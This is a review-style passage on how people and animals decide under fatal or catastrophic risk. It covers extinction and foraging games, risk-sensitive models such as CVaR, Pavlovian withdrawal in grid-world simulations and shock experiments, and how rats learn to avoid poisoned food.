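The later journal article, *Decision making under extinction risk*, reports three experiments and adds a third kind of disaster to the comparison. It models each player's strategy separately. The strategies were fairly good in outline, but players chased losses, responded too little to the size of the stakes (scope insensitivity), and neglected opportunity cost, meaning the earnings that extinction would prevent. In the Keep condition, extinction takes away only these earnings, so a player who ignores them has no reason to wait before gambling.

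People can also treat a disaster differently when they cannot avoid it. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment by Amy Perfors and Nicholas Van Dam on "black swans", rare events that wiped out people's earnings but let them go on playing. When only the riskier lottery could produce a black swan, people avoided that lottery even where it was the better choice. When both lotteries could, people preferred the riskier one even where it was worse. Participants planned all their choices in advance and saw no results, so the experiment shows how people react to a description of disaster, not how they learn from experiencing one.

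### Paying to make a fatal risk smaller

A follow-up, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, let players buy protection. On each of 100 trials, the chance of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and a player who went extinct lost both past and future earnings. Every 2p a player spent halved the risk on that trial.

Suppose a player has £1 at stake and can repeatedly pay 2p to halve the risk of losing it. If the risk is 10%, the first payment saves 5p on average and the second saves 2.5p, but a third would save only 1.25p, so she should pay twice. She should pay once if the risk is 5% and not at all if it is 2.5%. Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, did not adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. These results weaken the idea that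 people are well calibrated when they could lose everything.

People make a related mistake when they face several fatal risks at once. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, any one of which would wipe out humanity. The aim was to maximise the chance of surviving all three, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

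When a player must survive several independent disasters, the chances of surviving each one multiply, so raising the lowest chance can help more than its gain in percentage points suggests. Suppose the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the whole budget would raise it to 9%, while the chance of surviving another is 40% and the whole budget would raise it to 80%, with gains proportional to spending. Spending everything on the second gains 40 percentage points but leaves an overall chance of 4% × 80% = 3.2%. Spending everything on the first gives 9% × 40% = 3.6%. The best division, 60% of the money to the first and 40% to the second, gives 3.9%.

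In the first experiment, 783 participants spread money across projects more evenly than they should have. They rightly favoured projects where money achieved more, but gave too little to those addressing the disasters people were least likely to survive. Wordings that emphasised the chances of survival did not remove the pattern. Nobody's own money was at stake, so the experiment tests people's understanding of such problems more than their fear of them.

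### Virtual starvation

Christoph Korn and Dominik Bach modelled their games on foraging. In the first, reported in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (2015), 22 people received one or two energy points and chose between two places to forage for up to three days. Each day used up a point, and the chosen place offered some chance of gaining more. A player who reached zero starved and won nothing from that round.

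A player starts with 2 points, uses 1 a day, and picks a place with a 40% chance of finding 3 points each day. If she finds nothing on the first two days, which happens 60% × 60% = 36% of the time, she starves and cannot recover with a win on the third. Over three days she ends with 2.5 points on average.

The model that best fitted the choices had people weighing the average final amount against the probability of starving. Starving counted as winning nothing, so a player interested only in money could have considered the average and spread of the final amounts instead. The same model fitted best when the researchers presented the same final amounts as casino wheels with no mention of food, although most people gave starvation more weight in the foraging version. The result is broadly consistent with the energy-budget rule, in which the chance of falling short matters more than the average.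 However, the sample was small, and a starvation-based model fitted best for only 11 of the 22 people.

Players made a single decision per round in that game, but they had to plan ahead in the later one, described in Korn and Bach's (2018) *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*. Each round took place in a "forest", and players earned money only if they kept their energy above zero for five days. Every day they saw one of two kinds of weather, picked at random, and chose to forage or wait. They always lost 1 point if they waited. If they foraged, they gained points if they succeeded and lost 2 if they failed, and the screen showed the chance of success.

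In one of the forests, foraging succeeds 60% of the time in good weather and 10% in bad, and a success adds 1 point. A player with 2 points on the last day should wait, even in good weather, because she will still have 1 point at the end. With the same points and weather a day earlier, she should forage. Waiting would leave her with 1 point and force her to forage on the last day, when her chance of success, averaged over good and bad weather, is 35%. Foraging now gives her a 60% chance of reaching 3 points, after which she can safely wait. A player who considered only the displayed chance of success would make the same choice on both days.

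That displayed chance was nevertheless the best single predictor of players' choices, both for the 28 people who played in a brain scanner and for the 21 who played outside it. It was also the most useful shortcut, since a simulated player who relied on it alone starved 15% of the time, less often than with any other single cue. After Korn and Bach accounted for this shortcut, the full five-day plan best explained the remaining choices in the scanner group, and the evidence from the smaller group pointed the same way. People chose about 90 milliseconds faster when they followed the shortcut than when they followed the plan against it, and they were slower the more the two disagreed. They seem to have used the shortcut and corrected it with some planning.

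### Adding predators

Golowin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts*, added predators to the game. Their 29 participants each played 72 forests of eight days, starting with 4 or 5 of a possible 6 energy points. A forager who met a predator lost 3 points. In every forest, the weather that offered more food also brought more danger. The best plan favoured that weather in half of the forests and avoiding it in the other half.

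The model that predicted people's choices best did not plan ahead. It combined four cues:

- the chance of finding food
- the chance of meeting a predator
- whether the player was down to her last energy point, when waiting meant certain starvation
- whether she had more points than days left, when she could safely wait until the end

This combination predicted choices much better than any single cue or the mathematically best plan did. The last two cues matter because they decide the easy cases, so a player has to weigh food against danger only in the cases in between.

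The best plan still explained something about people's choices that the four cues did not. People who followed it more closely survived more forests (a correlation of 0.49), and choices moved closer to it during the experiment. In the forests where avoidance was better, people relied less on the chance of food and their choices matched the plan somewhat better, though the evidence for the better match is borderline (estimate 0.28, 95% interval 0.00 to 0.55). Golowin and colleagues do not claim that people calculated the plan. Giving the right weight to a few cues can produce much the same behaviour.

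They also concede that their predators, red frames moving over a grid, may not have frightened anyone. Players who lost a forest started the next one with their energy restored. Mice that fled a charging monster faced something closer to real danger, so the two experiments may have little in common even though both use the word "predator".

### Balloons and dice

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a well-known laboratory test of risk-taking that Carl Lejuez and others published in 2002, players aren't told the odds. A player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a few cents for each pump. She can bank the money at any point, but if the balloon bursts first, she loses the money from that balloon. In the standard version, the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of 128 pumps. A player who plans n pumps succeeds with probability (128 − n)/128, so her average earnings are highest at 64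 pumps, but most people stop well before that.

Players may stop pumping early because they dislike risk or because they expect the balloon to be more fragile than it is. Thomas Wallsten, Timothy Pleskac and Lejuez compared models of the task in 2005. In the best-fitting model, players start with a belief about how likely a pump is to burst the balloon, revise it after every balloon, and choose a target before they begin pumping. Players in this model also wrongly believe that every pump is equally dangerous, although the danger rises from 1 in 128 on the first pump to certainty on the last.

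*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, cites Lejuez's finding that people's scores on the balloon task correlate with the risks they report taking in everyday life. But when other researchers gave one group of people the balloon task, a bandit, two other games and three questionnaires, people behaved consistently within each game but showed little consistency across games or between the games and the questionnaires. The balloon score may depend more on how someone understands that task than on a general willingness to take risks.

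A dice game with the same structure removes the doubt about beliefs, because everyone knows how a die behaves. The player rolls as often as she likes, adding to her winnings for the round with each two to six and losing them all if she rolls a one. If each roll adds its face value, another roll gains her 20/6 points on average and loses her an average of a sixth of her winnings for the round, so she should stop at 20 points. The 85p limit in the Lose condition follows from the same reasoning. However, players in *Attenuated dynamic impulse control in risky action under the escalating risk* played about 245 rounds in 25 minutes, so no single loss mattered much.

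### Searching above a threshold

*Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Eric Schulz, Charley Wu and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the problem of exploring where some options are dangerous. Participants searched for high rewards among many options, and neighbouring options gave similar rewards. In the risky versions, they also had to avoid any option whose reward fell below a set threshold. Nobody told them which options those were, so the danger was ambiguous, and they could learn about it only by trying nearby options.

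Their choices resembled those of a safe optimisation rule, a kind of algorithm that computer scientists developed for tuning machines that a bad setting could break. For every option, the rule keeps an estimate of the payout and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, based on the payouts of neighbouring options. It then calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic figure:

lower bound = estimate − β × uncertainty

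upper bound = estimate + β × uncertainty

where β sets how cautious the rule is. It considers only options whose lower bound is above the threshold. Among these it looks for options that might turn out to be the best, and for options on the edge of the safe area that might show that more of their neighbours are safe. It tries the most uncertain of them.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and β is 2.

| Option | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
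|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already tried | 70 | 1 | 68 | 72 |
| B, next to A | 68 | 5 | 58 | 78 |
| C, further away | 65 | 12 | 41 | 89 |
| D, far away | 50 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

A purely optimistic rule such as UCB1 would try D first, because it has the highest upper bound. The safe rule excludes C and D and tries B. If B pays 72, the estimate for C might rise to 70 and its uncertainty fall to 8. C's lower bound is then 54, so the rule may try it next. If B pays only 52, C looks worse and remains excluded. The learner therefore keeps exploring outwards, but in small steps, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's novice helicopter pilot stays near the ground.

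The rule has to start from at least one option already known to be safe, and it depends on neighbouring options having similar payouts. If the payout drops suddenly between B and C, the estimate for C will be too high and its lower bound may be wrong. The rule will also never cross a strip of bad options to reach better ones on the far side.

Schulz and colleagues found that people adjusted how they searched to how risky the task was, but generalised from one option to its neighbours in much the same way. This suggests that people can separate their beliefs about the options from how much danger they will accept. The danger was a threshold in a game, and it is unknown whether people would search the same way if a mistake could hurt them.

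### Stated odds and missing experience

In the extinction, starvation and predator games, players saw the probability of disaster on the screen or could work it out. These games therefore test how people handle risk, not ambiguity. A player who picks the risky lottery learns nothing she could use later, so her choice cannot be directed exploration. Maier and colleagues propose versions with unknown probabilities as a next step. There, a player might want to try the risky lottery to find out how dangerous it is, but trying it could end the game.

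When people have to learn the odds for themselves, they usually choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, partly because a small sample often contains none. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring on each try, 36% of people will not see it in 20 tries. People also tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In an experiment on *rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people still gave too little weight to an event that was both rare and extreme, but the error was smaller.

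Those experiments let people go on choosing after the bad event. When the event is fatal, survivors' experience is a biased sample, and more tries cannot correct it. If 1,000 people each take a 5% risk of death 20 times, about 358 survive, and all of them have only ever had good outcomes. Maier and colleagues write that anyone who can think about the probability of her own extinction has never experienced it. They cite a review of research on natural hazards, which found that personal experience strongly affects how people perceive a danger, while the likelihood of a disaster has little effect. Participants in the Extinction Gambling Task could read the 5% risk on the instruction screen, but a driver who has sped for years without a crash has only her own record to go by.

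## Three models of caution: priors, risk objectives and a separate fear system

Researchers have modelled caution in three ways: as a pessimistic prior about hazards, as an objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and as a separate system that triggers withdrawal whatever the calculated value of carrying on. Each could explain why a driver who has never crashed still keeps her speed down. She may believe that crashes are common. She may know that they are rare but care so much about avoiding one that she drives as if they were common. Or she may brake whenever a lorry comes towards her, before weighing up the risk.

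Suppose a walker can take a short cut past a guard dog. Getting past is worth 1 to her, a bite is worth −5, and the dog bites 5% of the people who pass. On average the short cut is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7, so she should take it. If she wrongly expects a bite 30% of the time, she values it at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 and goes the long way round. If she knows the true odds but judges the short cut by the worst fifth of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR, with α = 0.2), she counts one bite for every three safe passages, values it at −0.5 and also goes round. If the barking makes her step back automatically, she may go round even though she knows the short cut is the better bet.

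### Expecting harm

The slot-machine experiment at Princeton gives good evidence that starting expectations shape people's choices. When the researchers changed the size of the wins and losses, choices mostly shifted as a model with prior expectations predicts. But only points were at stake. The balloon task is closer to a dangerous situation, and starting beliefs about how easily a balloon bursts also seem to guide players there.

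Evidence about people's real-life fears is weaker. *What's the Risk?*, a comparison of more and less fearful people, reports that fearful people overestimate bad outcomes in general and also dread the outcomes of specific events. Overestimation fits the first model, while dread could mean that a bad outcome counts for more. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the data, so the groups differed in size and in other ways, such as gender. They also did not assess participants for clinical disorders. It is unclear whether pessimism made these people fearful or fear made them pessimistic.

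A pessimistic belief can be about one's own ability to respond to a danger, rather than the danger itself. A walker who expects to freeze if a dog runs at her has a reason to avoid the whole street, even if she is right about how often the dog bites.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, looked for evidence of CVaR in the choices of 792 people who had played a game for an earlier study by Claire Gillan and others. On each of 200 trials, a player picked one of two pictures. Each picture led to one of two screens 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On that screen, the player picked one of two coloured squares and either won or did not. Each square's chance of winning drifted during the game, so players became less sure of squares they had not tried lately.

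In Gagne and Dayan's model, the player estimates each option's payoff and tracks how uncertain she is about it. She values the option by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of the payoffs she considers plausible. As α approaches zero, she values each option by its worst plausible payoff, much as the maxmin chooser does with Ellsberg's urn.

If her beliefs follow a bell curve and α is 0.2, an option's value is its estimate minus 1.4 standard deviations. A square she has been playing, with an estimate of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1, is worth 0.31. A neglected square, with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, is worth only 0.08. She therefore stays with the familiar square, even though its estimate is lower. A researcher whose model leaves out uncertainty would attribute this to habit or slow learning.

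Gagne and Dayan found signs that aversion to uncertainty can be mistaken for habit. When they included CVaR, their estimates of the more cautious players' learning rates rose, and their estimates of how much those players repeated choices simply out of habit fell, although some repetition remained. In a simulation, a player who met a run of bad results switched to the other option on trial 10 with α at 1, trial 11 at 0.6, trial 12 at 0.3 and trial 13 at 0.1. The opposite mistake is possible in Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts's board game, where habit could explain the uncertainty penalty.

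After a penalty for its extra parameters, the CVaR model fitted 40.2% of players better than a version with α fixed at 1. For many of these players the improvement was large, and many had an α below 0.2. On average, the CVaR model was only slightly better (a score of 368.8 against 371.5, where lower is better). The players were healthy volunteers playing for very low stakes.

The result is weaker evidence about attitudes to known dangers than it might seem. Gagne and Dayan point out that the spread in their model is uncertainty about the odds, so their measure mixes ambiguity with risk. Pessimistic beliefs might produce the same choices. The model assumes that a player's estimate for a neglected square drifts back towards 0.5, but a player who expected neglected squares to get worse would also avoid them, without giving bad outcomes any extra weight.

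### Worry as planning

Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, extended the account from avoidance to worry, which they treat as planning done while the threat is absent. Someone who gives great weight to the worst outcomes keeps finding threats that seem worth planning against, and so continues to look for ways to reduce them. The central claim is in the title of their 2020 conference paper, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*. On this view, a worrier plans well given an exaggerated aversion to risk.

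How much a person worries may depend on whether she assesses a series of events as a whole or step by step. Suppose each of four steps has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. If she values the whole series by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, she gets about +0.9, because nearly half of those outcomes contain only one loss and total +2, and almost all the others contain two losses and break even. If she applies the same rule to each step and adds the results, she gets −4, because the worst tenth of each step is a certain loss. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) predict from simulations of similar comparisons that encouraging people to take a broader view should make them less averse to risk.

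The same paper contains the clearest demonstration that a risk objective can imitate a pessimistic prior. A person can reach a prize only by surviving a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of death. If she judges each step by its worst tenth, half of the outcomes she counts are deaths, so she acts as if the danger were 50%. More generally, as long as α is larger than the true danger,

apparent danger per step = true danger / α

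An ordinary decision-maker values a prize two steps away at 90% of its full value, while a cautious one values it at 25%. In this problem, the cautious decision-maker would make the same choices as an ordinary one who believed that half of all steps were fatal.

Some evidence links such attitudes to worry and anxiety. Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, had people choose between options with narrow and broad ranges of payoffs. In two independent samples, people who tended to ruminate had lower CVaR estimates and liked the broad ranges less. Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, report that anxious patients avoided risk more than other people did but were no more averse to losses. This fits CVaR, which has no special dividing line between gains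 and losses, since adding 10 to every outcome of every gamble leaves the chooser's preferences unchanged.

Other findings are harder to explain as good planning for a cautious objective. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, a review, describes an experiment in which people learned which actions led to a token for winning money and which led to a token for losing it. Before each trial, they were told which token would count. When only winning was possible, they still had trouble ignoring what they had learned about the losing token, and chronic worriers had more trouble. Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* likewise describes worriers who plan around threats when doing so only harms them. If no loss is possible, even the worst tenth of outcomes contains no losses, so planning against them is not sensible at any value of α. Either worriers did not fully believe what they had been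 told, or something other than this risk calculation kept the threat in mind.

### A withdrawal reflex with a variable weight

Instrumental learning is learning from the results of one's actions. Pavlovian learning ties a signal to what follows it, and the response to the signal is automatic. In a classic experiment, an animal pressing a lever for food slows down or stops when it hears a tone that comes before a shock, although stopping does not prevent the shock. An animal can lose food through this kind of Pavlovian avoidance without gaining anything.

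Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, asked whether such a reflex could nevertheless help a learner explore safely. The main predecessor of their work is MaxPain (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017), an algorithm that learns about rewards and punishments separately and in parallel. In an ordinary learning program, a large reward can cancel out the memory of a painful route, but a program that stores pain separately keeps that memory however large the reward is.

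In Mahajan and colleagues' model, the instrumental system learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian system learns only how much pain to expect in each situation, and urges withdrawal in proportion. In simplified form,

urge towards an action = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × expected pain (for withdrawal only)

where ω is the weight on the Pavlovian system, between 0 and 1. The learner usually takes the action with the stronger urge, but not always.

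For the walker who knows the true odds, the short cut has a learned value of 0.7 and turning back has a value of 0. The expected pain is 5% of 5, or 0.25.

| Weight ω | Urge to walk past the dog | Urge to turn back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

At a weight of 0.9, the walker usually turns back, although her own calculation favours going on.

Mahajan and colleagues let the weight depend on how predictable outcomes are. The learner keeps a running average of its surprises, meaning the size of the gap between what it expected and what happened, whether the gap was good or bad:

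new average = old average + learning rate × (latest surprise − old average)

ω = κ × average surprise, up to a maximum of 1

where κ is a constant that the researchers choose. In their main simulation κ was 6.5, so an average surprise of 0.1 gave a weight of 0.65 and one of 0.05 gave 0.33. As the learner comes to predict what happens, the weight falls and the calculated values take over.

### Results in the grid worlds

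The researchers tested the model in grid worlds, simulated boards on which a program moves one square at a time. In the main one, the program started in one corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each painful square in between carried a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Each program made 1,000 attempts. The researchers measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps, averaged over ten runs.

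| Weight on withdrawal | Total pain | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Least of the fixed weights | More than with the flexible weight |
| Fixed at 0.9 | High, because the program lost its way to the goal | High |
| Flexible | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

Too much fear made a program unsafe as well as slow. One that mostly avoided pain wandered without finding the goal and kept slipping sideways onto painful squares.

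The flexible weight settled at 0.42 because the slips left some surprises the program could never learn to predict. A fixed weight near 0.42 might therefore have done about as well, but the main comparison tested only fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Mahajan and colleagues also tuned κ separately for each grid, and they claim only that some setting eases the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Better evidence for flexibility comes from a test in which they moved the goal to another corner halfway through. The program with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept its old behaviour, while the flexible one found the new goal efficiently.

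A fixed weight on withdrawal can hinder learning, as a T-shaped maze shows. The left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind squares that caused at least 0.5 in pain. After allowing for the delay, the right arm was slightly better. A program with no fear system went to each arm about equally often, but the stronger the fixed weight on withdrawal, the less a program learned about the value beyond the painful squares. Like the timid mice with the toy, programs with a strong weight avoided the evidence that would have changed their behaviour.

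The fear system also had to learn from injury. In the grid worlds, expected pain and average surprise both started at zero, so the system did not push the program to withdraw until it had encountered pain or surprise. The program started with a set of withdrawal moves, which the researchers had trained on the same grid using only punishments, as a stand-in for evolution. The pain totals cover only the 1,000 attempts after this training. One of the additional grids had a moving predator that ended the attempt on contact, but the program then began again and kept what it had learned. These simulations therefore model only learners that can survive their early mistakes.

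### Jellyfish and electric shocks

To look for a flexible weight in people, the researchers had 28 healthy adults each complete 240 trials in a virtual-reality headset. On each trial, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. Participants had about two seconds to touch it or pull their hand back, and then either got a painful shock on the hand or did not. The researchers set the shock at 80% of the strongest level each person said they could tolerate throughout the experiment.

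Touching a jellyfish of the first colour prevented the shock 80% of the time, while pulling back led to a shock 80% of the time. For the second colour, the odds were reversed. In the first half of the experiment, the other two colours led to a shock half the time whatever the participant did. In the second half, touching prevented the shock 80% of the time for one of them, and pulling back did so for the other.

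Participants got 89 shocks on average. The expected number was 120 for someone choosing at random and 66 for someone always choosing correctly, so participants had learned a good deal but were far from perfect.

The researchers then compared four models. The scores below estimate how badly each model predicts choices it was not fitted to, so lower is better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
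|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Adding a constant leaning towards touching or pulling back | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Adding fear with a fixed weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Adding fear with a flexible weight instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The flexible model predicted best, and its weight on fear fell over the trials, as the researchers expected. But the constant leaning, which for most people was towards touching, improved the predictions far more than fear did, and fear with a fixed weight added very little.

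The flexible model's better fit could partly reflect people becoming more decisive with practice, which would improve its fit even if their fear had not changed. In this model, as the weight on fear falls, the weight on learned values rises, so simulated participants choose more consistently as the experiment goes on. The other three models have no such feature.

Direct comparisons of behaviour were inconclusive. People's choices leaned towards withdrawal in the first half, and they were quicker to withdraw than to touch, but neither effect quite reached significance (p = 0.0504 and p = 0.088). The fall in this bias was not significant in either choices (p = 0.76) or reaction times (p = 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noisy measures, since a random touch or withdrawal looks the same as one caused by fear. They also recorded sweating and brain activity, but the participants'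 movements spoiled the data.

The design is also limited because outcomes only became more predictable, so fear might instead have faded with time, with practice or as people got used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would include colours whose outcomes become less certain halfway through. Two of the colours also became controllable when they became predictable. The researchers cite a 2022 study by Romain Ligneul and others which suggests that control over an outcome, not its predictability, determines how far Pavlovian responses take over.

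### What would tell the models apart

The guard dog example shows that repeated experience can distinguish a pessimistic prior from a risk-averse objective. Suppose the cautious walkers each have to use the short cut 100 times and get bitten five times. The walker with the pessimistic prior started as if she had already seen three bites in ten visits, so she now puts the chance of a bite at 8 in 110, or about 7%. At that risk the short cut is worth about 0.56, and she starts to use it. The walker who judges by the worst fifth of outcomes already knew the odds, so she learns nothing new and still goes round.

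Now suppose the dog bites only people who turn back, and everyone knows it.

| Test | Pessimistic prior | Risk objective | Separate withdrawal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 forced visits with a 5% danger | Caution fades | Caution remains | Depends on how far the weight has fallen |
| Withdrawal is known to bring the bite | She walks on | She walks on | She may still turn back |

The first test works only if the danger is real. If the dog never bites, each learner eventually finds that out, and even the worst fifth of outcomes contains no bites. That is one reason the mouse experiment with the harmless toy could not separate a prior from a risk objective. Caution from a risk objective can also fade in part. When a learner applies CVaR to her uncertainty about the odds, as in Gagne and Dayan's refitted game, experience shrinks that uncertainty and the caution that came from it, so only her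 caution about known odds should last.

Harmless exposure is also a poor way to distinguish a prior from a fear system, because the expected pain in Mahajan and colleagues' model is learned and would fall too. A better sign of a fear system is that people withdraw even when they know it is a mistake. The first jellyfish tests for this, because pulling away from it makes a shock more likely. A participant who has learned the odds therefore has no reason to pull her hand away, even if she has a pessimistic belief or gives shocks a heavy weight. The results for people were in the expected direction but inconclusive. Mahajan and colleagues cite firmer evidence from rats, a quarter of which froze and so failed a task in which they had to move to escape a shock. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which weak electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex altered people's Pavlovian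 bias when punishment was at stake.

Researchers have run few of the tests that would separate a prior from a risk objective. Shen and Dayan, in *Risking your Tail*, propose putting animals through a sequence of environments so that they learn what to expect of new ones. If priors matter, animals that have met mostly harmless objects should be bolder with the next one. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated players facing five balloons with the same unknown chance of bursting at each pump. The players' prior beliefs and their risk parameter α jointly affected exploration, so the number of pumps alone would not reveal either one. They left fitting the model to people's choices for later work.

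The simulations also show that the effect of α, a player's risk level, depends on how she applies it. She can set it once for the whole balloon or apply the same level again at every step. In Gagne and Dayan's examples, the player who reapplies it is more cautious. In the balloon task, the player who sets it once is more cautious, because each pump she survives is good luck and she must then become more careful to keep to her original plan. Gagne and Dayan found that the two-step game could not distinguish these players. They suggest navigation tasks, in which a person chooses how far to stay from a hazard, as a better test.

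None of these studies fitted all three models to the same people. Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single system that is more sensitive to punishment, or one that uses CVaR, could make similarly safe choices, but they doubt that CVaR could explain why withdrawal is faster than approach. They also borrow a distinction from Quentin Huys and others, by which CVaR is a correct solution to the wrong problem, because it maximises only the worst outcomes, and Pavlovian fear is a wrong solution to the right problem.

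The models also suggest different ways to help an anxious person. If her beliefs are too pessimistic, she needs experience of the thing she fears. If she gives too much weight to the worst outcomes of each step, it might help her to consider all the steps together. If her fear system does not become less active when life becomes predictable, Mahajan and colleagues suggest training her to tell what she can control from what she cannot. A trial that gave each kind of help to different patients could show which kind works for whom and provide evidence about the models.

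## Learning about danger without meeting it

The simulated learners in the grid worlds could learn to avoid a danger only by encountering it, but they could start again after every mistake. An animal that eats poison may die. Norway rats face this risk constantly because they eat almost anything, often live on food that people store or throw away, and cannot vomit. Much of their protection comes from learning about a food before they have eaten much of it.

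*The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* describes food neophobia, in which a rat at first avoids unfamiliar food, then samples it gradually, and eats more if it does not feel ill. If 1 gram of a bait makes a rat ill and 5 grams kill it, a rat that eats 1 gram and waits will recover and avoid the bait, while a rat that eats 5 grams at once will die. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's novice helicopter pilot, the cautious rat explores where it can still recover from a mistake.

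Some researchers think that rats became wary of new food because people kept trying to poison them, and that rats on rubbish tips, where the food changes constantly, are less cautious. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, tested this idea on about 50 wild rats at a farm near Warsaw. Nobody had poisoned the colony for four years, and its food ranged from stored vegetables to dog food. Each evening they put out three pellets of familiar feed, sometimes coating one with a new spice. On the first day of each of five spices, the rats took the spiced pellet last or left it. This would happen by chance about once in 243 times. In a second experiment with larger amounts, the rats often approached the spiced food and left without taking any. By the third day of a new flavour, they took it as quickly as ordinary feed.

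Modlinska and Stryjek conclude that these rats do not have food neophobia, and that the first-day delay was mostly a reaction to a new object. The results better support the weaker conclusion that the rats' caution was brief. The rats carried every pellet away, so the cameras could not record how cautiously they ate. The researchers also could not tell the rats apart, and a few bold ones may have taken most of the food.

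### Taste goes with illness

Some caution about food requires no experience. *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion* describes animals' inborn aversion to bitter tastes, which helps them avoid toxins. Rats also seem to have an inborn tendency to associate bad outcomes with some cues more than others.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water that set off a light and a noise when they drank it. Some rats then got an electric shock, and others became ill from X-rays or a drug. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats later avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water, while the sick rats did the reverse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues, shock made the rats avoid a pellet size and illness made them avoid a taste.

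*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* says that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later work supplied. For example, illness might make a rat warier of every taste without the rat linking the sweet taste to the illness. Ruling this out requires a control group that gets the taste and the illness at unrelated times. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found the same selective association in one-day-old rats, using the feel of a surface in place of light and noise. Rats that young have had almost no chance to learn that illness usually comes from food.

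Rats can also learn a taste aversion when illness follows a food by up to about six hours, whereas most other kinds of learning need the signal and the outcome to be close together. An animal may have eaten several foods in that time, so it has to work out which one made it ill. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Mice that had never tasted the drink developed a strong aversion to it, while those that had already drunk it on four days without harm still preferred it to water.

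Blaming an illness on a new food rather than a familiar one is close to what a statistician would advise. Suppose that one new food in ten is poisonous, that a poisonous food makes a mouse ill four times in five, and that other causes make it ill one day in twenty. If a mouse tries a new food and falls ill, the chance that the food is poisonous rises from 10% to 64%. If the mouse has already eaten the food safely on four days, the chance after the illness is only about 0.3%.

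Zimmerman and colleagues also found how the brain links a flavour to illness that begins later. In the central amygdala, 34% of the neurons they recorded responded to the new flavour, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. Almost all of them quietened after the mice stopped drinking. When illness began, signals from the hindbrain reactivated the neurons that had responded to the new flavour. Stimulating the hindbrain neurons without making the mice ill also produced an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one.

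### Smelling a safe meal

A rat can also learn about a food without eating any of it. Galef and Wigmore (1983), in *Transfer of information concerning distant foods*, let an "observer" rat spend time with a "demonstrator" that had just eaten, then offered the observer two foods it had never tried. Observers preferred the food their demonstrator had eaten, even when the demonstrator was anaesthetised behind a wire-mesh barrier, so they did not need to see it eat or behave in any particular way. According to Stephen Wigmore's 1982 master's thesis, *Olfactory Communication in Rats*, the researchers designed the experiments to resemble a successful forager returning to its burrow and meeting a colony member.

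Rats learn food preferences from each other by smelling the food together with carbon disulphide, a component of rat breath (Noble, Todd and Tuci, 2001, *Explaining social learning of food preferences without aversions*). This combination is evidence that another rat ate the food and survived long enough to come home.

Rats do not seem to learn to avoid a food from a companion that is obviously ill after eating it. In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, Galef and Whiskin put each observer rat with two demonstrators for 15 minutes. One demonstrator had eaten a new food flavoured with cinnamon and the other a new food flavoured with cocoa, and one of the two had then received lithium chloride, which made it ill. Over the next 22 hours, observers ate as much of the cinnamon food when the ill rat had eaten it as when the healthy one had. This casts doubt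 on a 1997 experiment in which Kuan and Colwill found that rats could acquire aversions from each other.

In *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin taught rats to avoid a food. The aversion was much weaker after the rats met companions that had eaten the food, even though those companions were sick from poisoning.

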